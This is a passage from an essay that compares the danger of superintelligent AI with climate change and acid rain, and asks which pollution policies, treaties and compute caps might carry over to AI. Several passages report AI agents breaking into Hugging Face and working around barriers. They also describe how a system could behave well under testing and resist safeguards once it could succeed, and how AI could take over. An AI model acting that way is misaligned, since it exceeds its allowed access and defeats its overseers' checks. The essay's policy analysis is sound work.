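People who expect an abrupt catastrophe think the doubling times will get shorter, because AI systems will do more of the research that produces their successors. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use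 of AI. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They also disagree about the cause of the speed-up. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. The cause matters because a speed-up that depends on companies' spending ends when the money runs out, whereas one that comes from AI could lead to further speed-ups.

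Some prominent researchers took the report as a sign that very little time remains. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects that systems emerging from such a feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Christiano and Cotra are married, and the magazine notes that even most people who share their fears expect such dangers in a few years, not a few months. The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls a loss of control during 2027 realistic but unlikely, and thinks some people are overreacting to the report.

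A doubling of research speed on tasks that are easy to check is far from a takeover within months, but it removes one reassurance, that AI had not yet noticeably sped up its own development. No comparable evidence suggests that global warming could reach a civilisation-ending level within a year or two.

### Whether climate change is an existential risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He gave climate change about 1 in 1,000 and AI that does not share human values about 1 in 10. The AI figure combines a roughly 50% chance that people build AI more capable than themselves this century with a one-in-five chance that, if they do, it causes such a catastrophe.

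Ord looked for ways warming could kill everyone directly and found none that seemed likely. Even 10°C or more of warming would leave parts of the planet habitable, though the suffering would be immense. His 1 in 1,000 estimate mostly covers mechanisms nobody understands yet. In 2024 he said the climate risk had fallen since he wrote the book, because the highest emission scenarios had become less plausible and scientists had narrowed the range for how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide.

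Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If both are wrong by that much in opposite directions, AI could be as little as 11 times or as much as 900 times as dangerous as climate change. AI ranks higher in both cases, but larger errors could reverse the ranking. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord exaggerates even the climate risk, since a search that found no convincing mechanism hardly supports a figure as high as 1 in 1,000. Nobody has a tested way to calculate the AI figure either.

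Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst climate outcomes, and that looking for a single way heat could kill everyone misses the more likely routes to catastrophe. Warming could cause wars or epidemics. It could also strain many countries at once, until failures in food supply, finance and government spread from one to another. And it could leave humanity unable to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

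Some of the evidence Kemp and colleagues cite is alarming. The four largest maize-growing regions produce most of the world's maize, and the chance that their production falls by more than 10% in any given year is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. In a scenario with fairly high emissions, about two billion people would live in places with an average temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today. Kemp and colleagues define 3°C of warming by 2100 as extreme. UNEP now projects 2.8°C under current policies, so the world could easily reach that threshold.

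But they give no probability of extinction. They argue that climate catastrophe is plausible and neglected, and ask the IPCC for a special report on it. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that researchers should not overstate catastrophic risks either, and that much climate research already relied on implausibly high emissions. This objection doesn't affect the maize figures, which depend on temperature and not on how likely the world is to reach it. It does affect the figure of two billion people, because fewer would live in such heat if emissions turned out lower.

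Kemp and colleagues make a good case that climate change is a catastrophic risk and could contribute to an existential one, but they do not show that it is likely to end humanity by itself. Similarly, someone who counts only direct extinction from AI will miss indirect routes, such as a war fought with AI-designed weapons.

Comparing the size of the two harms is therefore harder than the Spectator Australia or Hattiangadi and colleagues made it look. Climate change is already killing people and will almost certainly kill many more. The worst outcome from AI is larger, but its probability is much less certain. A less likely but larger loss can be the more urgent problem, especially if there is little time to prevent it, but the nearer harm still matters.

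### Dangers that can respond

A filter that removes 90% of the sulphur from a chimney's smoke today will remove about the same share tomorrow, because sulphur doesn't adapt to the filter. Warming can cause further warming, for example when thawing permafrost releases methane, but scientists can study and model that physical process. A capable AI agent might recognise a safeguard as an obstacle to its goal and change its behaviour to get past it. Tests on weaker systems could then mislead people, since a system might behave well while it is too weak to get past the safeguards and resist them only once it could succeed.

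With acid rain and warming, people have been able to observe damage, change the rules and observe again. The first serious failure of a superintelligence, however, could leave nobody able to learn from it and improve the next design.

People can still learn from smaller failures. OpenAI reports that its researchers put 77% more working weeks into safety and alignment in September than in January, with faster growth after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Responding to observed harm in this way also helped with acid rain. Whether it is enough for AI depends on how much people can learn about strong systems from weak ones, and whether they learn it before the next generation of models arrives.

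Sceptics answer that talk of AI "resisting" assumes these systems have goals, which is in dispute. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* ("Is 'superintelligence' approaching? Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype"), an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that the summer's hacking was fundamentally a security failure. In their view, the phrase "rogue model" shifts blame from the maker to the product.

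They are right about the blame, because a company remains responsible for software it failed to contain, however that software behaves. But the argument about resistance doesn't require AI systems to have desires. A chess program has no wish to win, yet it counters every attempt to stop it from winning. The agents at Hugging Face likewise looked for ways past obstacles. There is no longer serious doubt that existing systems can work around a barrier. Sceptics can still reasonably dispute whether future systems will pursue goals over long periods against people's wishes, and whether they would succeed.

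Pollution control has also faced opponents that could plan, but they were human. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and switch on full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which help to cause acid rain. The deception worked for years and ended when independent researchers measured the cars outside the laboratory. Prosecutors could then charge the people responsible, and the company had to fix or buy back its cars. These remedies worked because Volkswagen was never more powerful than the governments regulating it.

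### If people lose influence slowly

Some people who fear an existential catastrophe from AI think it could come gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes a "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence seizes control, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

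*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow loss of human influence that needs neither a hostile AI nor a sudden leap in ability. Governments and companies now depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives them a reason to look after people. If AI takes over those roles, that reason weakens. A company that replaces its staff with AI may be keeping up with competitors, and a ministry that lets AI draft its decisions may be saving money. No single step hands over control, but after enough steps institutions may no longer need to listen to people.

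The climate comparison fits this scenario much better than it fits a sudden takeover. As with climate change, the harm builds up from many separate decisions, the people making them gain while much of the harm falls on others, and there is time to notice and respond. The scenario also resembles the cascades Kemp and colleagues describe, in which a slow build-up can still end in a sudden breakdown.

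*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these gradual scenarios because they all assume that AI progress will continue without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their account doesn't depend on a single breakthrough, but it does require AI to become good enough to replace people across most of the economy and government, which is itself a large assumption.

There is also no equivalent of Keeling's measurements, because nobody has agreed on how to measure the influence people have lost to machines. Losing that influence would weaken people's means of getting it back. Voters can still pass a carbon tax in a hotter world, but if their government no longer needs them, passing a law may change very little.

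## Which policies carry over from pollution to AI

People can borrow policies from the pollution cases without first settling whether the AI warnings are true, just as someone can buy a smoke alarm without expecting a fire. For any particular policy, the policy-lesson argument is:

1. The policy worked (or failed) against pollution because the problem had a certain feature.
2. The danger from superintelligence has the same feature.
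3. So the policy will probably work (or fail) for AI.

Governments have almost ended the production of CFCs and have cut sulphur emissions in Europe and North America by 80% or more, but greenhouse gas emissions are still near their peak. These precedents could support either optimism or pessimism about AI, so it matters why the three cases went differently.

### Who bears the cost

Economists call pollution an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. Acid rain from Midwestern power plants killed fish in the Adirondacks, and the price of the electricity didn't include that damage. Similarly, an AI company earns the revenue from a more capable model, while everyone shares the risk of losing control of it. Companies left to themselves will therefore take more risk than is good for the world, even if their managers are decent people.

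Externalities that cross borders also create a free-rider problem. Suppose ten countries share a climate, and cutting a tonne of emissions costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage, spread evenly among them. A country that makes the cut pays $50 but avoids only $20 of damage itself, so it does better to let the other nine act. If all ten reason this way, none of them cuts emissions, even though each would gain $150 if they all cut a tonne.

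AI companies, like polluters, are tempted to skip precautions. A company that delays a model for safety testing loses sales, while its rivals share the benefit of the added safety. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September call for slower development, that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent a career on climate change, suggests that this may make AI the easier problem. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%. Their governments could in principle regulate about 90% of that capacity, whereas the two countries produce less than half of the world's greenhouse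 gas emissions.

The small number of AI companies helps less if any one of them could cause the disaster alone. Each tonne of carbon that one country avoids emitting helps a little, whatever other countries do. But if one superintelligence could kill everyone, restraint by nine companies achieves little once a tenth builds it. Amodei gives this as a reason why self-regulation isn't enough, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

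Being first is also worth much more in AI, which can give companies a much stronger reason to break a promise. A power company that refused to clean its smoke only saved some money, while an AI company may believe that the first superintelligence will bring its owner a large share of the economy.

The owner of a coal plant could live upwind of it, but the developers of a superintelligence that killed everyone would die too. This gives them some reason to be careful even if they care only about themselves, but their own deaths would be less than a millionth of the harm. If a company with 5,000 employees takes a 1% risk of human extinction, the expected loss is 50 lives inside the company and about 80 million outside it. Even the selfish reason to be careful disappears if the employees think a rival would take the same risk anyway, because stopping would then cost them their profits without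 making them any safer.

### Whether anyone knows the cure

In May 2023, soon after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton said that AI might be a more urgent danger than climate change. He said the cure for warming was obvious, "just stop burning carbon", but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). If Hinton was right, governments can't simply copy pollution laws for AI, because those laws mostly required companies to do things engineers already knew how to do, such as removing sulphur from smoke.

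People who want a ban answer that "don't build superintelligence" is just as short an instruction. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls an international ban the only solution. U.S. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

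Hinton and the campaigners are answering different questions. Hinton, who called a pause "utterly unrealistic", wanted the benefits of advanced AI and was asking how to get them safely. The campaigners are asking how to avoid the danger, and are willing to give up the benefits to do so. They are right that not building superintelligence would avoid the danger it poses.

Ending the use of fossil fuels was easy to propose long before it was practical. The 2023 Second Thoughts essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975. Governments could begin to phase out coal once people had another way to make electricity. The equivalent for superintelligence would be a system that provides most of the benefits without the danger. Today's AI may be a partial substitute, since it can already help with science and medicine, but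 companies that expect far more from its successors won't see it as equivalent.

Dahlgren argues in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that AI safety, like climate policy, now lacks political will more than technical fixes. She quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who used to think that controlling AI would need a deep new insight and now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem. If he is right, Hinton's contrast is weaker than it was in 2023. However, nobody can test the 40 measures on a superintelligence, whereas engineers had tested sulphur scrubbers on real power plants.

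### What a cap would have to measure

The American sulphur market worked partly because instruments could measure each ton at the chimney and a ton from one plant could roughly substitute for a ton from another. A cap on AI also needs a quantity that officials can measure and that rises and falls with the danger.

Regulators have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. If a company trains a model for three months (7.9 million seconds) on 32,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total is:

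32,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.9 × 10^6) ≈ 10^26 FLOP

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Biden administration's export rules, which the Trump administration dropped, used a threshold of 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

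On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold at that level would miss some capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point in California, but since June it has recommended 10^25, which would cover more of its own models.

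backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Someone replied that the word "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. That is a fair correction, and a lower line would catch many of the rest. But the line would have to keep moving. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model of any given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Part of that fall comes from better algorithms, which a limit on operations does nothing to restrain. A ton of sulphur dioxide didn't become more harmful each year, and even so the sulphur cap turned out too loose.

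Companies have also changed how they use computing power. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining took 90% to 99% of a model's compute when the EU drafted its AI law. Developers now gain much of a model's ability in other ways, such as training it on a stronger model's outputs, and rules often don't count the compute these methods use.

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss instead. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Companies would agree on common limits, and none would cross the next one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomed the idea but objected that the measure leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining.

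Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply, makes the same objection. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores on an index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
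| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that such a limit could push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach agents to pursue scores. Power companies similarly met local air standards by building taller chimneys.

Letting AI companies trade computing permits would add a danger. When one power plant sold a sulphur permit to another, total pollution stayed the same. If ten AI companies each had a permit for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and nine sold theirs to the tenth, total computing would also stay the same, but the tenth company could now train a model with 10^26 FLOP, which would probably be more capable than any model the ten would have trained separately. A limit on each training run, with no trading, avoids this.

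Letting the limit on AI capability rise as safety improves resembles the critical loads that European negotiators used for acid rain, which depended on how much acid a district could absorb. Chemists knew how to measure that, but AI researchers have no agreed way to measure how much capability a company can keep under control.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful pollution treaty. The original 1987 agreement required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Every country has since joined, and production of the chemicals the treaty covers has fallen by about 99%.

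This was possible partly because only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest could expect to sell the substitutes. The United States also had good reason to act whatever other countries did. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official estimates that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut CFCs alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion.

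The treaty changed the incentives for other countries. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. Poor countries got an extra ten years to comply and a fund to cover their costs. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

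AI shares the first condition, since few companies work at the frontier. Governments could also copy the trade rule. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members open their combined market only to companies that accept safety tests and independent audits. A company that needs customers would take this seriously, but the rule would have less effect on a military project or on a company that expects superintelligence to be worth more than all its present sales.

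The other conditions are mostly missing. In 1987 the American government had an estimate of what it would gain, whereas estimates of extinction risk from AI run from under 1% to near certainty. Training a model leaves no trace in the air. Clean energy is now often cheaper than coal, but Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI. That is partly too pessimistic, because customers will pay more for a model that reliably does what they ask. But they can't easily tell whether it would still do so if it became able to escape control, so they won't pay more for the kind of safety that matters most here.

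### Known and unknown thresholds

Fear of a shared disaster might persuade people to cooperate even when each would rather leave the work to others. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this on 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each player had ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, every player lost €15 from a separate sum. Players could pledge an amount beforehand, but these pledges were not binding.

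A group could reach 150 chips if each player gave all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, at a cost of €6 per player. If the others gave their share, a player gained nothing by holding back, because falling even one chip short would cost that player €15.

In another version, the players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the giver. With the usual five cents from the pool, the giver gets back 20 cents for a chip worth €1. The ten players together get €2 from that chip, so the group would do best if everyone gave everything, but each player does better by keeping the expensive chips.

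When players knew the threshold, at least eight groups in ten reached it, even when the size of the loss was uncertain. When the threshold was uncertain, players gave less than they had promised, and most groups gave fewer than 100 chips, which made disaster certain for them.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible tipping points in steps. With the game's payoffs, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. Players became much more willing to cooperate when the range was narrow.

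Superintelligence resembles the version of the experiment with the uncertain threshold. People may lose control of AI at some level of capability, but nobody knows which, so each company can tell itself that its next model will be safe. The experiments suggest that companies will promise more restraint than they deliver, and better forecasts would change that only if they greatly narrowed the uncertainty. The comparison is rough, because governments can inspect and punish one another, which the students couldn't do, but the students had no prize for crossing the threshold first.

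Governments can also set a limit themselves. The 1.5°C climate target gave advocates a number to hold governments to, even though no sudden physical change is known to occur at exactly that temperature. But *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that when 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. Crossing a limit that people have chosen also doesn't itself trigger a disaster, so the limit restrains only companies that fear a penalty.

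### Promises and inspections

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits": monitoring of each model during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method.

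In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticizes the pact. By law, any agreement CFIUS makes with a company must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The pact's signatories wrote that they "believe each company should" adopt the four layers. Government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The signatories used the firmer word "will" only when promising to meet regularly and set standards.

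In November Amodei outlined a much stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The law would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Regulators could stop a model that passed a capability threshold if safety had not kept up, but Amodei does not say where the thresholds should be.

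The table sets both beside the older agreements.

| Agreement | Main commitment | Who checks | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sulphur law, 1990 | A permit for every ton | Monitors on each chimney | $2,000 fine per ton |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Fixed cuts by fixed dates | Countries report, and anyone can sample the air | Possible loss of trade in CFCs |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | A pledge that each country sets itself | Countries report, and experts review | None |
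| White House accord, 2026 | Four layers of controls | An outside auditor working with each company | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | Tests, waiting period, capability thresholds | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | Regulators can block training or release |

The accord is most like the Paris Agreement, though the Paris pledges at least contain numbers that outsiders can check. A weak agreement can be strengthened over time. The 1979 acid rain convention required no definite cuts, but European governments promised a cut six years later. The accord's signatories wrote that it might later make sense to turn its steps into law. But six years may be too slow for AI, because companies release new models every few months.

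A stricter law would still need a way to check compliance. Anthropic says it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop others. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see training begin. Its author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company also disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who would audit the required risk assessments and expects that a company could satisfy the wording while evading the purpose. Even METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, had to leave most of its best evidence out of its published assessment.

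Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things companies could report: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These are more directly related to the danger than a count of operations, but all three come from the company's own records.

Agreements between rival governments are harder to check for AI than for pollution. In the 1970s, measuring stations across Western Europe could show that every country received its neighbours' sulphur, and nobody had to enter a foreign power station to find out. A government that wants to know what a foreign data centre is training has to see its records or install devices on its chips. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that each increase in certainty may expose more of the other side's secrets,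 while any remaining doubt lets opponents at home demand more inspection. In 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and Moscow offered three, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Chip factories may be easier to watch than data centres. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose that factories stop making chips suitable for training and instead make chips that can only run approved models. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it depends on one German firm for mirrors. The researchers estimate that going well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years, which would be hard to hide. They think such a pause could last a decade or more, but acknowledge that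 this depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that efficiency is improving quickly.

### China's change of course

In 1997 American senators refused binding climate targets unless developing countries, including China, accepted them too. Many American officials now cite China as a reason not to slow AI. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could safely slow down, and none had a clear answer. She argues that the obstacle is largely psychological, because a country that always wants a bigger lead will never feel ready to slow down.

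China's climate record is a reason to think its position on AI could change. It long refused binding targets and contributed to the failure of the Copenhagen summit in 2009. It now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined, though it is still the largest emitter. But China changed largely because clean energy became a profitable export and reduced its need for imported fuel. Limiting AI would not give it a comparable product to sell. China and the United States do share an interest in avoiding accidents. In 2024 they agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, and this autumn the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

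Restraint by the leading country may also be less futile with AI than with carbon. When one country burns less oil, the price falls and others may burn more. If American AI companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. The article still predicts that limits on American computing power would shrink the lead, and nobody has tested its estimates. But a slowdown that shortened the lead by a few months would not necessarily put China ahead.

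### Living with the danger

Adaptation saves lives. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970. After the country had built shelters and a warning system, another severe cyclone killed about 3,400 in 2007. Sweden adapted to acid rain by spreading lime in thousands of lakes while it waited for other countries to cut their sulphur. Climate campaigners nevertheless long treated adaptation as surrender. Al Gore, the future American vice-president, dismissed it in 1992 as a kind of laziness, though he later changed his mind.

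*Notes from the other existential risk* urges people in AI safety not to repeat the mistake. It quotes researchers at GovAI, an institute in Oxford, who argue that controlling which AI systems people build becomes harder as the number of developers grows, so society must also become better able to withstand those systems. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues include measures to strengthen society in this way in their plan, partly because these would be useful even if AI research is never fully automated.

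This lesson carries over well to catastrophes that people could survive. Fixing software flaws before AI finds them, or preparing to make vaccines quickly, would reduce the harm from an attack whether a person or an AI started it. The lesson carries over badly to extinction, because a superintelligence could look for ways around these defences, and nobody would survive if they failed completely.

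### Whether disasters produce laws

The environmental record gives limited support to people who expect a frightening enough accident to bring strict regulation. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the floods in Pakistan in 2022 did not lead to climate laws anywhere near the scale of the problem. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites the philosopher Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change also needs a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old system.

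The London smog of 1952 fits this account. It killed about 4,000 people by the first estimates, but the government was reluctant to legislate, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act only in 1956, after an official inquiry and a campaign by MPs. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments agreed on two treaties in five months, but these covered warning and helping other countries, and a treaty on the safety of reactors took eight years. Even a disaster that isn't real can prompt action. West Germany cut sulphur faster in response to the supposed death of its own forests than it had in response to the dead fish in Scandinavia.

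The break-in at Hugging Face has had a modest effect so far. The White House accord includes a promise to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but it is voluntary. The Foreign Affairs article *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, republished in Russian, argues that such incidents are too remote from most people's lives, and have done too little damage, to sustain political pressure by themselves.

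Elections may do more. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash that gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. Four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting, might win that many votes.

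## What the comparison does to public opinion

People who compare AI with climate change are often trying to win public support, either for strict laws on AI or against them. Whether the comparison persuades anyone is unknown, and nobody seems to have published a good test. Such a test would show some people a warning about AI that mentions climate change or acid rain, show others the same warning without the comparison, and measure how each group's views changed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists climate change among many analogies for AI, but it covers how well analogies fit, not how audiences react to them.

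Researchers have run experiments on related messages about AI or climate, and pollsters have asked Americans about both dangers. The results give some idea of what a direct test might find.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Many critics say that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* examines a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* made this complaint and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead.

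Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five short news items that either presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its present harms or praised its benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

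The extinction stories made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The stories did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. But in the third and largest experiment, readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

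Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the stories had no effect, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% test by luck. They therefore applied a stricter standard, which the drop of 0.42 narrowly failed. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, notes that Hoes had called the fear of extinction "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result, so any bias probably favoured finding a drop.

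The experiments measured what people said just after reading a few headlines. A person can rate ten dangers as serious at the same time, but a newspaper that puts AI on its front page has to leave something else off. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it does not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

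Studies of the Covid pandemic suggest that a new danger can draw attention away from climate change without reducing worry about it. Psychologists had proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new danger displaces an old one. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that Covid had reduced their concern about the climate. Matthew Sisco and colleagues also found that worry about Covid did not displace worry about climate change, but that attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose. Covid disrupted daily life far more than AI has so far. If it didn't displace worry about the climate, talk of superintelligence probably won't either, though it could still displace climate news.

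Some people complain that AI risk distracts from climate change. In 2023 Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked Americans who rejected that year's statement on extinction to explain why. Of these, 36% said other problems mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often. One respondent wanted resources diverted from AI to climate change. Younger objectors were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%). Since 31% of the sample had rejected the statement, about 11% of all respondents gave this reason.

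The complaint has some basis, because some people who expect superintelligence within a few years do say that warming in 2100 no longer matters. But polls give no sign that the public thinks this way. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. If that had displaced worry about the climate, the latter should have fallen. In March 2026, Gallup found that 44% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming, just below the record of 46% in 2020. (Both surveys came before September's warnings, and worry about the climate might have risen further without AI.)

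Anyone who blames extinction warnings for a loss of attention or money also has to show that the warnings caused it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth in AI investment than talk of extinction. AI and climate change also overlap as subjects, because data centres use a lot of electricity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about two thirds of Democrats are highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. News about AI can therefore add to concern about the climate as well as compete with it.

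### Telling people that scientists agree

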